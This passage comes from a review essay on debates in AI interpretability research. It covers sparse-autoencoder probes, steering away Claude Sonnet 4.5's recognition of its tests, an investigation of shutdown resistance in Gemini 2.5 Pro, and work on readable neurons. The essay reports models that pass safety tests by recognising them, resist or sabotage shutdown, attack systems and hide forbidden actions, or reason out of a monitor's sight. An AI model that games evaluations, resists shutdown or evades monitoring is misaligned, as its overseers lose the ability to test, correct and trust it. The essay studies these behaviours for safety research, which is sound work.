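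The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, the probe's performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE can apparently perform almost perfectly in ordinary tests and still discard information needed under new conditions.

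This result alone did not change the team's course. Harmful intent might be a poor test concept, because it may not reduce to a few simpler ones even in a perfect SAE, and the researchers were no longer sure that an ideal SAE should outperform the alternatives. But other groups had reported disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, also compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on many datasets. SAE probes rarely did better, and Smith and colleagues describe the exceptions as cases with very unreliable labels or perhaps very little data. If SAEs were the breakthrough that many had hoped for, successes should have been easier to find. The team cut back its work on improving SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

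SAEs did help with one part of the experiment. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data, which probably also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues found such dataset faults with simpler tools, though. The team still recommends SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for. In another project the team supervised, SAEs revealed features that indicate whether a model has learned facts about a person or thing. Changing those features could make the model invent an answer or respond that it didn't know. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, the team advises them to collect examples of it and train a probe.

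### Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises its tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one saying in effect that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a steering vector for evaluation awareness. When the team subtracted this vector, the model behaved badly in about 8% of cases, according to *A Pragmatic Vision*.

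Nanda's team treats this as a model of useful work because researchers repaired a safety test with only a vague idea of what was happening inside the system. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better, although in 2024 the team would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier. Nanda said in his talk that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless here.

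The experiment gives good evidence that 0% was wrong, but the 8% figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low because subtracting the vector only partly removed the problem. The vector might carry concepts related to misalignment as well as test recognition, in which case the steering would have caused some of the bad behaviour and the figure would be too high. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. Lindsey's team found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the measured rate depends on which vector researchers choose. They can't just choose the vector that gives the highest rate, because that would favour vectors that cause misbehaviour.

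The case also supports using simple methods more than it supports starting with a proxy task, because the work began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro resists shutdown

The next case didn't involve a model's internals. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a task, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the models had a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes how Nanda's team investigated the cause of this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

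The team asked Gemini to solve a series of maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. It had to run a command to get each problem. On the third request, it received a message that the next request would shut it down. The team counted Gemini as complying only if it ran the command again immediately. Trying to save its work first counted as resistance, a much stricter standard than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage.

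The researchers then read Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish the maths or avoid losing its progress. It often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Sometimes it ran no command, because it thought that was how to accept the shutdown. This suggested that Gemini was confused by two conflicting instructions, so the researchers told it which one took priority.

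| What the team told Gemini | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. If Gemini still resisted 0.3% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs, so the true rate under the clearer instructions is probably below that. The same instructions worked in all 500 runs with OpenAI's o3 and all 500 with o4-mini.

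But these figures apply only to one environment and one wording. Palisade's own clarified prompts had not eliminated resistance, and Google DeepMind found that they were also less effective than its own prompts in its environment. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. According to *A Pragmatic Vision*, Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with the team's instructions. Nanda's team couldn't investigate these closed models and could only guess that they treat a shutdown script as a coding puzzle.

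Palisade's paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted shutdown. The clarity of the instructions affected how the models behaved, as Nanda's team would expect. However, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Ambiguous wording alone doesn't easily explain that difference.

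One commenter on the Gemini study objected to treating confusion and self-preservation as alternatives. A model that resists shutdown because it wants to finish its work is following the reasoning that worries safety researchers, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody turns the model off. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that might help a model reach a goal. Nanda replied that a narrow version of that reasoning, about one task the user had set, was enough to explain this case. Models might also have a general tendency to preserve themselves, but he no longer considered this experiment evidence for it.

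Nanda is right that the experiment doesn't show a general wish to survive, but the commenter is also right that the narrow version could still be dangerous in a capable agent with ambiguous instructions. Google DeepMind acknowledges a real risk of accidents. The case is still strong evidence for method minimalism, because reading and rewriting text produced an explanation that held up under several attempts to disprove it, and reverse-engineering a model as large as Gemini would have taken far more work. But this approach depended on Gemini writing down its reasons, which newer models may do less often.

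### Where interpretability can still help

The shutdown study is a small example of what the team calls the science of misalignment. Suppose a model adds a security flaw to important monitoring software. If it did so to escape oversight, its developers should raise the alarm. If it was just confused, they still need to fix the fault, but it is much less frightening. *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* presents finding the cause as a more manageable version of proving that a model is aligned, because researchers have to explain only one action. This approach doesn't show them how to deal with a model that has never visibly misbehaved.

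The Sonnet case illustrates another use, keeping tests valid when models can recognise them. Developers can make tests more realistic, but the team expects models to eventually recognise those too. Steering has different weaknesses, so it could still work when realism fails.

Researchers could also use interpretability to find out what a safety technique has changed in a model. In model diffing, they compare a model's internals before and after some training, as Venhoff and Arcuschin did with reasoning. A developer might use this to check whether training against deception had made a model more honest or only more careful to hide its deception.

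The most ambitious proposal is to influence what a model learns. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team also supervised, tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. They found the directions in activation space that represented the unwanted concept and removed them during training. This can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. A related technique, preventative steering, adds the unwanted concept during training, which makes the model less likely to learn it, and stops adding it afterwards.

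In 2022 Nanda expected the pressure of training to break any interpretability tool used in this way. His team still says that enough pressure will break them, but hopes that light pressure can work when a model could learn either of two solutions and one is only slightly easier to learn. Developers would have to modify their training systems considerably to use these methods, and the methods would have to work better than simply improving the data.

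### Finding the sentence that mattered

A single action is hard to explain when a model has reasoned at length before taking it. Most interpretability tools are designed to study one forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A model with 50 layers performs about 100 sequential steps in a forward pass, but about 100,000 while it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Suppose it spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach to a maths problem, writes "Wait", finds its mistake and solves the problem another way. The last forward pass may only copy an answer from earlier in the text. The important step could have been noticing the mistake, choosing the new approach or carrying it out.

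Thought Anchors, a project that Nanda's team supervised, treats each sentence a model writes as a step that depends on the sentences before it. The companion post explains that researchers can measure how much a sentence matters by having the model continue 100 times from before the sentence and 100 times from after it, then comparing how often it gets the right answer. If the model succeeds 40 times without the sentence and 85 times with it, the sentence raises the chance of success by about 45 percentage points. The margin of error is about 12 points either way, so 100 attempts are enough to detect an effect this large but not one of 5 points.

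This method works only with text, but researchers can use it to decide where to apply other tools. It also avoids a problem with editing a model's reasoning by hand, which can produce text the model would never have written and so reveal little about its normal behaviour. But it can't find a decisive step that the model never wrote down. The team expected developers to eventually move to models that reason in vectors instead of words, and wanted researchers to find ways to translate that reasoning back into language.

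Some of Nanda's work in 2026 has gone in that direction. Besides the study of probes in Gemini, he co-wrote *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a workshop paper listed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. The December posts had recommended both lines of research, so the two projects look like a continuation of the approach. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that his team now prioritizes research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

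## Where do other researchers agree and disagree with him?

The researchers who responded to Nanda's December 2025 posts argued mostly about what the field would lose if nearly everyone worked the way he described, and few objected to the projects themselves.

### Can anyone fully understand a model?

Leo Gao made the main case for the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion. He compares testing a model's behaviour to fixing a program with print statements, which display values as the program runs. Each run gives the programmer only a little information, and she may draw the wrong conclusions from it. A debugger lets her look inside the running program, and she may suddenly see that several of her assumptions were false. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way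 when behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether the model is scheming.

He also wants knowledge that will outlast current models, because he expects AGI to look very different from them. Developers who understand why a safety technique works, rather than having found it by trial and error, have a better idea of which changes might break it. Nanda's team replies that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models if they arrive soon, and that much of what interpretability researchers learn doesn't transfer to new systems. Both points are reasonable, but the reports that Astra is a looped transformer suggest that designs can change even on a short timeline.

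Gao's evidence of progress comes from circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. In 2022, researchers studied how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had over 1,500 channels (more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each), and they didn't try to explain the neurons. Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A researcher can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

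The newer circuits also pass a slightly harder test. To check that a circuit can perform a task on its own, researchers replace the activations outside it with their average values. The 2022 team averaged over sentences of the same type, which can preserve hints about the task, while Gao's team averaged over all kinds of training text.

However, Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, so the comparison with 2022 is not direct. Gao guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models, but accepts that it can't itself scale to the most advanced ones. He hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

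Gao also acknowledges that every existing interpretability method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers have devised. He thinks this leaves the field plenty of room to measure progress. He worries more about incentives, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than older ones. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

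One commenter doubted that the goal of fully understanding a model makes sense. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about the model, no person can hold that much detail. Even with unlimited time for each question, she would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates her answer. She might settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, but even this is difficult. When researchers disable one component, for example, others sometimes compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled component did. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call this reduced goal "ambitious".

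This is a strong objection to full understanding, and it resembles Nanda's point about proving a negative. It is a weaker objection to the debugger argument, because a debugger can help a programmer who has never read most of the program. The commenter liked most of the research Gao recommends and thought it more likely to apply to very different future systems.

Another commenter gave a better reason to keep some ambitious work going. If developers use an interpretability tool to find bad behaviour and then select against it, they also favour models whose bad behaviour the tool misses, which limits how useful any such tool can be. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause of the problem, and might be harder to evade. This commenter would call a line of research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour. Nanda allowed for that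 possibility when he made an exception for research done by AIs.

### Does measuring progress prevent breakthroughs?

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability as basic science in 2023, made a similar argument against Nanda in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision*. Ngo thinks important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who keep asking how their work will have an impact are less likely to make them. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years.

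He also complained that many safety researchers have a "marginalist" mindset, in which they look for modest reductions in risk and no longer try to solve misalignment. He later clarified that he mainly meant other parts of the field and considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than those.

Rohin Shah replied that Ngo should acknowledge that some people expect such work to reduce the risk substantially. These people are still trying to solve the problem, but they think humanity could survive without anyone understanding intelligence from first principles. Shah thinks the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Someone else worried that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now concerns safety researchers. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning researchers set this aside in favour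 of results that were easier to measure.

Nanda's team expected the objection and said it "might be true", but still advised that the next researcher to join the field should probably be more pragmatic. The team also describes its two-week limit as a point for making a conscious decision. A researcher can stay with a hard problem for much longer by trying one approach after another, and some subjects, such as new model architectures, need more time. The team finds it hard to work out which ideas deserve persistence.

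Historical examples can't settle this, because people remember Newton and forget the curious researchers who found nothing. Ngo's argument is strongest against applying Nanda's advice to everyone, which Nanda doesn't propose. Ngo's argument would matter more if funders and laboratories all made the same choice at once, since each could assume someone else was paying for the basic science.

Gao is closer to Nanda here than to Ngo. He values open-ended exploration but also thinks a healthy field needs good feedback from experiments. He and Nanda differ over what to measure. Gao would test whether an explanation of a model's parts is accurate enough to replace them. For instance, researchers could predict a feature's activations from its written description, substitute the predictions for the real values and see whether the model still performs well. Nanda wants evidence that an explanation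 helps with something outside interpretability.

Nanda's experience with SAEs supports his side, since his team improved an internal measure for months without learning whether SAEs were useful. Gao's tests are harder to pass without real understanding, but work could still do well on them without making any difference to safety. Gao replies that companies have made AI much more capable with imperfect measures, replacing them as they went.

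### Did Nanda change course too late?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing his change of mind, since "most people pivot quietly", but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 agenda for the field, because he doubted it would work. He blamed interpretability's long dominance on a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah.

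Christopher Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from doubt to outright dismissal, even though the number of successes was rising fast. Hendrycks has a point about foresight, because Segerie made several of Nanda's later arguments in 2023 and Shah conceded some of them at the time. But the failure of one goal doesn't show that studying a model's internals is a mistake, and Anthropic's repair of its tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is evidence that such study can be useful.

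### Training AI to explain AI

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) answers both Nanda and Gao. The essay credits pragmatic researchers with testing their work against real behaviour, but argues that they pay too little attention to how a model builds complex computations out of simpler ones. Ambitious researchers take this structure seriously, but their approach is indirect and may be impossible. The proposed alternative is to train an AI assistant to understand the model:

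1. Researchers choose a task that the assistant can do well only if it has learned something about the model's internals, such as predicting what will happen when they change an activation.
2. They train it on a very large number of examples, in the hope that it becomes better at this than any person.
3. They design it so that people can get at what it has learned.

In a system called Predictive Concept Decoders, one part compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second part predicts the model's behaviour from this list alone, and later uses it to answer people's questions about the model. People can read the list, so they have some way to check what an answer is based on.

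More data and computing power should make such an assistant better, which is an advantage over reverse-engineering by hand. The essay also suggests that a good enough assistant would understand the whole model. But people would have only the assistant's answers, not that understanding, so they would need a way to tell when it was wrong.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) took up a similar idea at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in ordinary English, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

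In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents using other methods and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This improves on the earlier Anthropic exercise, in which some successful solutions amounted to searching suspicious training documents.

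The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful English, so in principle the two copies could develop a code in which a sentence reads like an explanation but carries its information some other way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings from the audit with other methods. Users of the tool will have to do the same, especially when a description is surprising.

Nanda has little reason to reject this approach, because it gives researchers tasks with measurable results and is similar to his own work on activation oracles. His rule about simple methods still applies, so a trained assistant is worth the extra effort only if it does better than a probe or asking the model directly.

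### Are individual neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reopened the question of whether ambitious interpretability is feasible. If single neurons make sense, researchers can study a model directly instead of first training an SAE to untangle it. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

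Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model with the neuron that responded to both cat faces and cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated concepts together. In his small versions, a neuron instead covered a broader concept, such as cars in general rather than one kind of car.

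He also thinks that many neurons only seem to detect unrelated things. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each side a "pole". In early checks of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. He could not yet explain 2–4%. He warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what she considers "one thing", so Nanda could still be right that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

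Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, followed in November with more formal tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen groups and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

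They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one in words. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate the missing values where it had been strongly active. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

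Researchers elsewhere have found similar things. A 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that describing a model's computations takes no more neurons than SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron contributes the name "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

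Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little of it in the neurons but thinks something like it occurs in the residual stream (the activations that each layer reads from and adds to), where there is more need to compress information. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

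Readable neurons may also be too numerous for people to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in error within Goodfire's 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size, though by less, in the other three model families that don't use mixture-of-experts. At one second per neuron, reading descriptions of all the neurons the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take about 79 hours.

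A researcher with a specific question can ignore most of those neurons. But to show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, she needs a good reason for each one she ignores, so the commenter's objection to Gao still holds. AI agents could examine the neurons, as Goodfire's already do, but then the outcome again depends on automated research. Goodfire has given good evidence that a model's parts are easier to understand than most researchers thought in 2023, but as Segerie points out, harmless parts can still be dangerous when they work together.

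Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, ran the sort of practical test that Nanda asks for. Neurons chosen with the help of their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Nanda's team had found something similar with SAEs. The neurons did better at other tasks. They steered models about as well as trained methods, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appear only to hide it. Nanda could accept all these results and still recommend a probe when researchers know what they are looking for.

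### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team had been closely associated with the ambitious approach, so its update of 3 December 2026 is the clearest sign of agreement with Nanda. Some of Lindsey's reasons for the change are very close to Nanda's. Lindsey argues that researchers need interpretability for safety work now, because models already misbehave in ways that have real consequences. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Nanda's team had proposed this kind of investigation a year earlier, calling it the science of misalignment.

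Nanda and Lindsey put different weight on black-box methods. Nanda's team recommends trying them first, and they were enough for its study of shutdown resistance in Gemini. Lindsey is concerned that these methods are becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that developers urgently need better ways to monitor activations directly. His view is compatible with Nanda's rule about trying simple methods first, but it suggests that those methods will fail more often than Nanda expected in 2025.

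Lindsey's team still does basic science alongside its safety work. It studies how models think and generalise, and has started new lines of research that describe a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.
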